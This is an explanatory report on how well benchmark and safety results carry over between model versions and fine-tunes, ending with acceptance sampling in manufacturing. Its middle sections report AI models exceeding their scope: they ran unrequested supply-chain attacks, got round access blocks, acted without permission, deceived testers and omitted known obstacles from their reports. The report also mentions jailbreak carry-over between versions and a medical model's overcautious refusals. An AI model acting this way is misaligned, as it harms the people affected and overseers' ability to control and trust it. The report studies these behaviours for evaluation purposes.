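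*Zipbench* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It built short tests using the weaker 75% of models and used them to predict the scores of the stronger ones. Its own method missed the true score by 3.2 points on average, compared with 3.9 for tinyBenchmarks, an established alternative, and 28 for the worst method. A random sample of about 140 questions would also be off by 3.2 points on average for a model that scores 65%. An error of 3.2 points is tolerable when choosing between very different models, but it is larger than the 2.3 points that GPT-5.5 gained over GPT-5.4 on SuperGPQA, although part of the error cancels when both versions answer the same items.

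*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) randomly split 65 models into 55 for fitting and 10 for testing, and repeated this 20 times. With a random split, most test models have both weaker and stronger models in the fitting group, so predicting their results well is only weak evidence that the method would work on next year's release.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares models by the content of their stored answers, even when they answered different questions. A company with scattered records from several old versions could therefore use more of them. But the predictions still come from earlier models, so a random sample would be safer for finding out whether a new version is better than all of them.

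### Signals that an answer has got worse

Jia Sheng and Yiwei Lu of the University of Ottawa tried to predict negative flips on individual items. Their August 2026 paper, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, covers five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of open models, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. They treat a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a borderline case because the new model is much stronger. The six benchmarks are MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming).

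Some of the signals come from one model. The simplest is confidence, the probability that the model gives to its own answer. For multiple-choice questions they also tried the gap between the two leading options and how widely the model spreads its attention over the text. Other signals compare the versions:

- **Output divergence** measures how far the probabilities of the answer options, or of each next word, have moved.
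- **Likelihood drift** measures how much more probable one version finds a given answer than the other does.
- **Representation drift** measures how far the model's internal numbers for the same text have moved.

To test whether a signal adds information beyond the new model's confidence, Sheng and Lu first predicted flips from confidence alone, then added that one signal and measured the improvement on items they had not used for fitting. They measured it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen item that stayed correct. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

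On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone reached 0.82 to 0.85, and the other single-model signals rarely added anything. Likelihood drift helped more often on harder mathematics and on code, but not reliably.

| Update | MATH: confidence alone | MATH: gain from drift | HumanEval: confidence alone | HumanEval: gain from drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 0.68 | +0.08 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 0.61 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.04 |
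| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.63 | +0.06 | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.75 | +0.04 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 0.67 | +0.06 | 0.42 | +0.22 |

For the Mistral update, the same signal improved predictions on mathematics and worsened them on code. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat using the best one alone. The HumanEval figures are uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips on that benchmark.

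These results cover only items that the old version got right, and a customer handling live requests usually doesn't know which those are. On all the MMLU-Pro items, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because many of the answers the new model is unsure of are ones the old model got wrong too. Output divergence shows the same problem more clearly. It scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on questions the old model had answered correctly, where any change of option is a flip by definition, but between 0.67 and 0.77 on the full set, where a change may equally be a correction.

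Sheng and Lu also used a single answer per item at temperature zero. Some of their flips may therefore come from items where two answers were nearly tied, and low confidence would be good at identifying those items.

Sheng and Lu propose using the signals to send the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model as a fallback. When they chose the requests with a cross-version signal, this repaired 27% to 31% of the flips in the three cases they tried. But it also replaced correct new answers with wrong old ones. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one case, stayed level in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third, the Gemma update on HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 problems, so that gain is about three problems, and Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results.

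Customers of closed models can't copy the scheme, because most of its signals require the weights or internal values that providers don't expose. The scheme also requires the old version to stay in service, and its cross-version signals require running each request through both versions.

### Whether safety follows capability

The capability index could be used to anticipate unsafe behaviour in a later version if such behaviour rose or fell steadily with capability. AISI tested in a simulation whether three OpenAI models would attack software outside the scope of their task without being asked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed such an attack in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

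Three versions are too few to support a forecast, even though their scores appear to follow a trend. The method used for the GPT-5 series, applied to the steps of 6.3 and 22.9 points, gives a 95% interval that extends 183 points either side of their mean, which is wider than the whole 0 to 100 scale.

OpenAI's own tests of Sol and Astra suggest the opposite. All the figures below are rates of unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI's come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with Astra.

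| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked a decoy planted outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get round a warning or access block | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: caused harm in a simulated workplace, default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| AISI: completed an attack outside its scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Someone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have predicted that Astra would complete fewer attacks than Sol in AISI's simulation. The results may conflict partly because AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. If Sol attempted an attack in 30% of runs and succeeded in a fifth of those, it would complete attacks in 6% of runs. If Astra were more skilled, it could attempt attacks just as often and complete nearly five times as many. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since AISI found that Astra engaged in this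 kind of attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, as well as completing more attacks.

OpenAI's comparisons may also overstate the new model's improvement. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and a new version with different weaknesses will tend to do better on them even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges that its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) puts older models at a disadvantage for this reason. However, it wrote the test with warnings after Astra's training ended, and says it built no training environments to target the decoy test.

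*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing their cause. It notes that the gap between the models is only two- to threefold in realistic workplaces, and that minor misbehaviour in simulated coding work was about as common as before. The workplace gap is that small only under the default policy, which tells the model when to ask for approval. Without the policy, the rate fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. The decoy test used the hardest tasks OpenAI could find, so Sol's rate started unusually high and had more room to fall. The evidence is consistent with both the critique and a real improvement that is uneven across situations.

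A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, which is a weakness of both sets of tests. AISI called this the main limitation of its results. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

OpenAI's improvement did not continue in later versions. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes exceeded its authority. It had improved in other respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but that this persistence could also lead it to carry on without permission.

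OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and by 9 points on one of scientific work. Its safety results were mixed. The system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it was less resistant to jailbreaks before OpenAI adjusted what it refuses. OpenAI also found that an earlier update, GPT-5.6, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended.

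In a larger comparison, a 2025 competition where nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, size and raw capability also had little to do with how well a model resisted. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that Claude models held up best, including the small, older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The competition did find that attacks carry over from one version to the next. One prompt worked 58% of the time on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 50% of the time on its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prompts that made an old version fail are therefore worth trying first on a new one. AISI likewise considers past incidents a valuable source of tests, but it warns that evaluators also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown. It considers how to do that an open problem.

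## Whether results survive fine-tuning

When a company fine-tunes a model, the published benchmark results are usually only for the parent model it started from. Fine-tuning often changes behaviour that the training data doesn't cover, including whether the model refuses harmful requests, though the company may assume that training on support tickets or medical questions leaves everything else as it was.

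### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the usual kind, a developer collects requests and the answers the model should give. The software calculates the model's probability for each word of an answer, adjusts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities, and moves on to the next examples. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tune uses

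*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices, *r* (the rank) is their width and *α* is a scaling factor. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains only 131,072 numbers for it, or 0.8% as many. But the product *BA* has an entry for every weight in the matrix, so training a few numbers can still alter all 16.8 million.

The same weights produce many kinds of behaviour, but fine-tuning rewards only the answers in its examples. If a company's 5,000 examples include no refusals, the training doesn't penalise a change that makes refusals rarer.

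Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked such a change in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. They used the differences between these copies and the original to define a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary questions and answers and measured at each step how far its weights had moved in each direction.

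The weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. The safety score for the model's answers fell from about 5 to 4 early in training, when the weights were moving fastest, then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. A developer who tested an early checkpoint would have been wrongly reassured about the final one.

However, the danger direction may also reflect the training method used to create it. Wang and colleagues created it by supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, the same method they used to train the model on harmless data. They used a different method for the safety direction. Some of the movement towards "danger" could therefore be an effect of this kind of fine-tuning on the weights, regardless of whether the data is harmful.

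Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning can undo safety training. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so fine-tuning on examples that all start answering immediately could undo it. Another is that safety depends on a small, distinct part of the weights, which training on other tasks overwrites. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this second explanation is contested, because other researchers could not cleanly separate changes that affect safety from those that affect capability.

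### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, a finding that goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average.

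*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that have since found the same effect in more models and with narrower data. Even training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, made a Llama 2 model less safe. One group found that the harmless examples that reduced safety the most tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. Screening training data for harmful content would not remove these examples.

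Deliberate attacks have a much larger effect. In one experiment, fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mixtral models on harmful examples reduced their refusal rate on unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%.

### One recipe, five random seeds

Fraser and colleagues then tested how repeatable the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data is. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, separately on 14,624 examples from Alpaca and 14,624 from Dolly, using versions of the datasets without safety-related questions. They ran each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of 100 checkpoints. A follow-up experiment added 50 more.

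They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, covering 44 topics from insults to financial crime. An LLM judge decided whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that did.

Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, with identical data and settings. The second model fulfilled about 40 more of the 440 requests.

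Some of this gap is random variation in the answers, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. Each score has a standard error of at most 2 points, so five tests of an unchanged model would typically span less than 5 points, but these five scores span 9. The seeds therefore probably produced models that differed in safety, although this was the widest gap in the study.

A range of 9 points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4. For a sixth run of such a fine-tune, the method used earlier for the GPT-5 series would give a 95% prediction interval of about 12 points either side of the average.

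In the follow-up experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written itself. Training on these did far less damage. With the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one epoch but ended up slightly less safe than the parent. The damage therefore seems to come from what is new in the data, not from the mechanics of LoRA. It may also matter that a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them probably changes the weights less.

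The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, but it links to the releases without that training. If Fraser and colleagues used those releases, part of the rise in harmfulness could come from the models learning to answer requests at all, and not from losing their tendency to refuse.

A smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had the opposite result. After fine-tuning on the same data through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful than its parent. A safety evaluation appeared in OpenAI's training log, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that the company had added safeguards during or after training. Results for open models may therefore not apply to fine-tunes that a provider trains and hosts, or vice versa.

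### When safety benchmarks disagree

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, from the same laboratory, followed this up in June 2026 with *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings each, and tested every checkpoint on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. The main judge was Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

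Whether a fine-tune looked safer than its parent could depend on which benchmark the prompts came from. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-8B on GSM8K, the model's final rate of harmful answers was well below the parent's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 clearly malicious requests.

The parent gave harmful answers to about 5% of the prompts, or about 22 of 440. When the rate is this low, a few changed answers can decide which model looks safer.

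The table below gives the percentage of harmful answers on all 1,840 prompts, for the parent and for the most accurate fine-tune on each task. Science10k has science questions with reasoning, ARC has multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a text.

| Model | Parent | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
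| Llama-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in the other five. Qwen-4B, by far the least safe parent, improved on three of the four tasks, so a parent's bad safety result doesn't reliably carry over either.

The two highest rates, both for ARC, are probably misleading. ARC's training answers are single letters, and models trained on them began to answer other questions with a single letter too. When asked for help with a crime, one of these models might reply "C". Llama Guard classified many such replies as unsafe, although they gave no harmful help and showed only that the model had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

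This is the main reason Vishnubhotla and colleagues want researchers to measure capability alongside safety. They recommend always checking the perplexity of a fine-tune's answers, which measures how improbable the text is according to another language model. High perplexity is a sign that the answers may be incoherent and that the safety score is unreliable. They also argue that researchers should choose training settings by accuracy on the task, as a company would. Otherwise, a study may measure the safety of a model that nobody would deploy.

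A fine-tune that answers in single letters could still be unsafe when prompts use the format it was trained on. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work showing that models sometimes give harmful information when a request is rewritten as a multiple-choice question. They suggest converting safety prompts into the fine-tune's training format.

The choice of judge can also change the result. The judge supplied with SORRY-Bench measures compliance, while Llama Guard measures harm, and an answer can engage with a request without being harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-1B on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall.

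The two Canadian studies also found different effects from longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level with more epochs, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually got worse in the first two epochs and then recovered. The studies used different models, datasets, training settings and main judges, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

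Some training methods can protect refusals, but they need testing too. SafeLoRA, for example, removes parts of the weight change that conflict with a model's safety training. On GSM8K, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama-8B gave harmful answers to 2.5% of prompts, compared with 6.9% for ordinary LoRA, but its accuracy was 50% instead of 68%. A version chosen for accuracy was nearly as accurate as ordinary LoRA and gave harmful answers to 3.2% of prompts. On Science10k, however, SafeLoRA made Qwen-8B both less accurate and less safe.

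### Fine-tunes that people have published

Laboratory fine-tunes may not resemble the ones that companies download and use. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 published medical models with the general-purpose models they came from. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as an instruction to ignore an emergency alarm. An LLM judge counted a response as a violation if it broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

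The medical models had lower violation rates than their parents in seven of the 14 pairs. Their rate was 3.4 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.45). UltraMedical models were safer than their parents, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The small version of Google's MedGemma was less safe than its parent, and the large version was safer. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether a model is safer than its parent just from knowing that it is a medical fine-tune.

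Some of the models had limited room to get worse on this test. Llama models, which many of the medical models were built from, already had an average violation rate of 81%. The result might be different for parent models that refuse most harmful instructions.

Nakao and Takemoto also added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with the highest violation rates. For most of them, the reminder made little difference to how often they refused harmless instructions. But the small MedGemma refused 7% of harmless instructions without the reminder and 96% with it, which would make the robot useless. A safeguard that works acceptably on other models therefore needs to be tested separately on a fine-tune.

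*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested published derivatives of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 15 public benchmarks. The table shows how many points each derivative gained or lost compared with the parent. Higher scores on the first two measures mean safer answers. General ability covers knowledge and reasoning.

| Derivative | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | General ability |
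|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −5.4 |
| Average | −3.1 | −0.6 | −9.0 |

These averages are lower than the losses Han and Takahashi report, which are 4.9, 4.8 and 9.5 points. These averages also include Meta's original Llama-3.2-1B as a derivative, although it is the model from before instruction training. Without it, the average loss on cyber misuse falls to almost zero.

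All seven derivatives lost general ability, a more consistent result than on either safety measure. Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand, and some are deliberately unsafe, so the averages don't describe published fine-tunes in general. The safety score also may not be very sensitive to refusals. The "abliterated" model, whose refusals had been deliberately removed, lost less on harmful requests than four of the others did.

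### Emergent misalignment

The worry in the cases so far is that a fine-tune will comply with harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Unlike Alpaca or Dolly, the training data was harmful, but only in one narrow way. Han and Takahashi (2026) still list the effect among the main findings on how fine-tuning damages safety, though the explanation for such damage remains disputed. Refusal benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting this effect because they contain only harmful requests. A model could refuse all of those and still give dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question, so the owner of a fine-tune needs to test ordinary questions as well.

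### Whether the best parent makes the best fine-tune

Developers differ in how much they prepare their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and a company's own fine-tuning may remove the advantage this preparation gives. The model with the highest benchmark score may therefore not be the best one to fine-tune, though companies often choose on that basis.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 open models. With the same pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU, a knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a math test. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same large set of questions similar to those in the tests. The older models gained much more, and the difference between the groups fell to half a point on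 both tests. The newer models' lead had apparently come from better preparation for this kind of test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 24 benchmarks and 61 models. They tested each model as released on every benchmark. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each benchmark on its training questions and tested that copy on the remaining questions, which required 1,464 fine-tunes.

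The study compared benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 afterwards. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on the order of about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

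Rankings of models as released therefore can't all predict rankings after fine-tuning well. If they did, they would agree with one another about as well as the later rankings do. The ranking on NQ-Open, a question-answering test, must have changed a great deal, since its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment with Llama and Qwen models. These are the accuracies in percent before and after fine-tuning on each task.

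| Model | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 10 → 36 | 26 → 55 | 19 → 69 | 42 → 87 |
| Llama-8B | 46 → 68 | 48 → 74 | 76 → 86 | 72 → 91 |
| Qwen-4B | 58 → 73 | 29 → 75 | 78 → 87 | 87 → 90 |
| Qwen-8B | 44 → 77 | 24 → 78 | 86 → 91 | 87 → 91 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen-8B came last of the four models on Science10k. Afterwards it came first on every task, and the models ranked in the same order on every task except BoolQ, where Llama-8B and Qwen-4B swapped places with scores less than a point apart. Some parent models may have scored low because of how they formatted their answers, since the scoring program looked for the final answer in a particular form. Fine-tuning teaches a model that form, so a parent can score low despite having ability that shows after fine-tuning.

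Zhang and colleagues also looked for a measure of the parent model that predicts the ranking after fine-tuning. Perplexity on ordinary text from Wikipedia and similar sources predicted it well for models without instruction training, with an average tau of 0.78, but the average was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. A company that starts from an instruction-tuned model will therefore learn more from fine-tuning two or three candidates on a sample of its data and comparing the results than from perplexity.

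Agreement after fine-tuning is high partly because the models range so widely in size, from 70 million to 14 billion weights. Almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest, but a company usually chooses between models of similar size. The study also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning, so agreement may be lower on tasks that are harder to teach.

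Train-before-test measures only how models rank on the task each copy was trained for. It doesn't predict the score a company's fine-tune will reach, since every model could gain 5 points or 50 without changing the order. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test what the copies had lost on other tasks or whether they still refused harmful requests, so the model that ranks first after fine-tuning may be the one whose refusals dropped the most.

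### What a parent's result tells the owner of a fine-tune

On the task the company trained for, the fine-tune should beat the parent's score. The size of the improvement can't be predicted from that score, but the company can easily measure it by holding back some of its own examples for testing.

For other abilities, the parent's score probably overstates how well the fine-tune will do. All the Llama derivatives in Han and Takahashi's audit did worse on general knowledge and reasoning, though larger or more gently trained models may lose less. Losing chemistry knowledge may not matter to a company whose fine-tune fills in insurance forms. If the model also answers customers' questions, the company should run the parent and the fine-tune on a set of those questions and compare the results item by item.

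Fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's safety score, so the parent's score is a useful baseline but doesn't reliably predict the fine-tuned model's score. The fine-tuned model's owner needs to run both models on the same harmful prompts with the same judge, using more than one benchmark. The test should also include harmless prompts, to detect whether the fine-tuned model refuses too much or has stopped making sense. Someone should read a sample of the answers, since the judge may score unusual formats incorrectly. The owner may also take on legal duties by modifying the model.

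Results for a separate filter that screens requests and answers should hold up better, because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the filter's weights. But the filter will have different answers to screen. If the fine-tuned model complies with more harmful requests, a filter that misses one harmful answer in 20 will let more harmful answers through.

A parent model's result on a particular question is weak evidence of how its fine-tune will do on that question. Even two BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on several percent of items. If certain answers must stay correct, the company therefore needs to test those questions on the exact weights it will deploy, and again whenever it repeats the fine-tune.

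## How manufacturers infer the quality of a production lot from a sample

Manufacturers have judged untested units by tested ones for about a century, and statisticians have worked out how often the method is wrong. A lot is a batch of units made to one design under essentially the same conditions. In acceptance sampling, a buyer tests a random sample from a lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result.

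Ammunition is the classic case for sampling, because firing a round to test it destroys it. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but skipping tests altogether would risk failures in battle. Sampling also makes sense when testing every unit would cost too much or take too long.

The method began in the telephone industry, although NIST traces its first use to the US military's testing of bullets during the Second World War. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, a textbook chapter on quality control, Harold Dodge of Western Electric, which made AT&T's equipment, wondered how many units an inspector needed to test from each lot. He and his colleague Harry Romig had produced tables of sampling plans by 1927 and completed a set for the US Army in 1942. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the Army's tables, the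 Navy's tables and wartime research at Columbia University were combined in 1950 into a military standard, MIL-STD-105.

### Deciding on one lot

The simplest kind of plan has two numbers, the sample size *n* and the acceptance number *c*:

1. Draw *n* units at random from the lot and test them.
2. Count the defective ones.
3. Accept the lot if there are *c* or fewer, and reject it otherwise.

Take a plan with *n* = 50 and *c* = 1, so that the buyer accepts a lot if the sample contains no defective units or one. If a share *p* of the units is defective, the probability of acceptance is

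(1 − *p*)^50 + 50 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^49

The first term is the probability of finding no defective units, and the second is the probability of finding exactly one. When 1% of units are defective, the terms are 0.605 and 0.306, so the buyer accepts about 91% of such lots.

| Defective units in the lot | Probability that the buyer accepts it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
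| 10% | 3% |

The plan's operating characteristic curve plots these probabilities against the share of defective units. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the worst quality the buyer can tolerate and then drop straight to zero, but only testing every unit achieves that.

The two points on the curve that matter most in a contract are the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. The producer's risk is the probability that the buyer rejects a lot of acceptable quality. If the two sides agree that 1% defective is acceptable, this risk is 9%. The consumer's risk is the probability that the buyer accepts a lot of unacceptable quality. It is 28% if the two sides set the unacceptable level at 5% defective, and 3% if they set it at 10%. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives 5% and 10% as the usual values for the producer's and consumer's risks. At a consumer's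 risk of 10%, this plan protects the buyer only against lots that are at least 7.6% defective.

With the same 50 tests, the buyer can reduce one risk only by increasing the other. If the buyer sets *c* to 0, they accept 8% of lots that are 5% defective, down from 28%, but they also reject about 40% of lots that are 1% defective. Reducing both risks takes more tests. For a lot of 1,000 units, the textbook gives a plan with *n* = 134 and *c* = 3, which accepts 97% of lots that are 1% defective and 8% of lots that are 5% defective.

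Dodge and Romig reduced the number of tests with double sampling, in which the buyer first tests a smaller sample and stops if the result is clear. In the textbook's example, the buyer tests 88 units, accepts the lot if at most one is defective and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the buyer tests another 88 and accepts the lot if at most four of the 176 are defective. The protection is about the same as with a single sample of 134, but for lots that are 1% defective the average number of tests is only about 106. The method is impractical when each round of tests takes days.

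The size of the lot matters much less than the size of the sample. Under the plan with *n* = 50 and *c* = 1, a lot of 200 rounds with exactly ten duds passes 24% of the time, compared with 28% for a very large lot with the same share of duds. Destructive testing therefore uses up a much smaller share of a large lot, since 50 rounds are a quarter of a lot of 200 but only 0.05% of a lot of 100,000.

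NIST stresses that a sampling plan is meant for deciding whether to accept a lot, not for estimating its quality. The plan gives the buyer a decision rule whose error rates are known in advance. If one unit in a sample of 50 is defective, the buyer accepts the lot, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of defective units in the lot runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%.

The buyer can't tell from those error rates how good the accepted lots are. Sampling can separate good lots from bad ones only if the lots differ in quality. If a supplier's process steadily produces 5% defective units, the buyer accepts 28% of the lots, but on average these are as bad as the 72% it rejects, because chance alone determined which lots passed.

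### What makes the inference valid

The calculation depends first on random selection. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last edition of MIL-STD-105, requires inspectors to choose units at random "without regard to their quality". If an inspector takes all 50 rounds from the top crate, and the factory filled that crate before a tool wore out, the sample shows only what the factory was making before the wear, and the formula no longer applies to the lot.

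A random sample is enough to support a conclusion about the average of any collection of objects, however mixed. The buyer usually wants to know more than the average, so the standard also requires each lot to consist, as far as practicable, of one type of unit made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time.

Suppose a lot of 1,000 rounds contains 900 good ones from one machine and 100 from a faulty machine, of which 30 are duds. The lot is 3% defective, and the plan with *n* = 50 and *c* = 1 accepts it more than half the time. A soldier who receives only rounds from the faulty machine can expect about 30% duds. Inspectors who know about the two machines can treat the rounds as two lots, or sample from each machine in proportion to its output. The standard allows proportional sampling, but the sample would then include only about five rounds from the faulty machine.

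All the units must also share a design. Buyers often check the design separately on early units before approving production (a first article test), so acceptance sampling only has to show whether the factory is still building that design correctly.

The third condition is that the lots form a series from "a stable environment", which the sampling plans assume. The standard's main measure, the acceptable quality level (AQL), is the worst average share of defective units that counts as satisfactory over a continuing series. The AQL alone doesn't determine the risk for a single lot. For an isolated lot, the standard advises buyers to consult the operating characteristic curve and choose a plan based on the quality level they want to reject.

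### How evidence passes from lot to lot

Dodge (1946) asked whether a buyer could link the test results from a series of lots or had to consider each lot on its own. MIL-STD-105 links them through switching rules, under which inspection starts at a normal level and becomes stricter or lighter depending on the results of recent lots.

| Change | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The buyer rejects two lots within a run of five or fewer |
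| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row pass with few defective units in the samples, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | A lot fails or comes close to failing, or production becomes irregular |
| Stop accepting lots | Five lots fail during tightened inspection |

The plan with *n* = 50 and *c* = 1 is the standard's normal plan for lots of 151 to 280 units with an AQL of 1%. The tightened plan has the same *c* but raises *n* to 80. The table below uses a formula from *Attribute Sampling Plans* for both plans and leaves out reduced inspection and the stopping rule.

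| Defective units | Accepted under normal plan | Accepted under tightened plan | Average number of lots before tightening | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 81% | 47 | 89% |
| 2% | 74% | 52% | 9 | 56% |
| 5% | 28% | 9% | 3 | 9% |

A supplier with the agreed defect rate of 1% spends most of the time under the normal plan and loses little. A supplier with a 5% defect rate moves to the tightened plan after about three lots and would trigger the stopping rule about six lots later. The buyer therefore gets nearly the full protection of the tightened plan against bad suppliers without keeping good suppliers on it for long.

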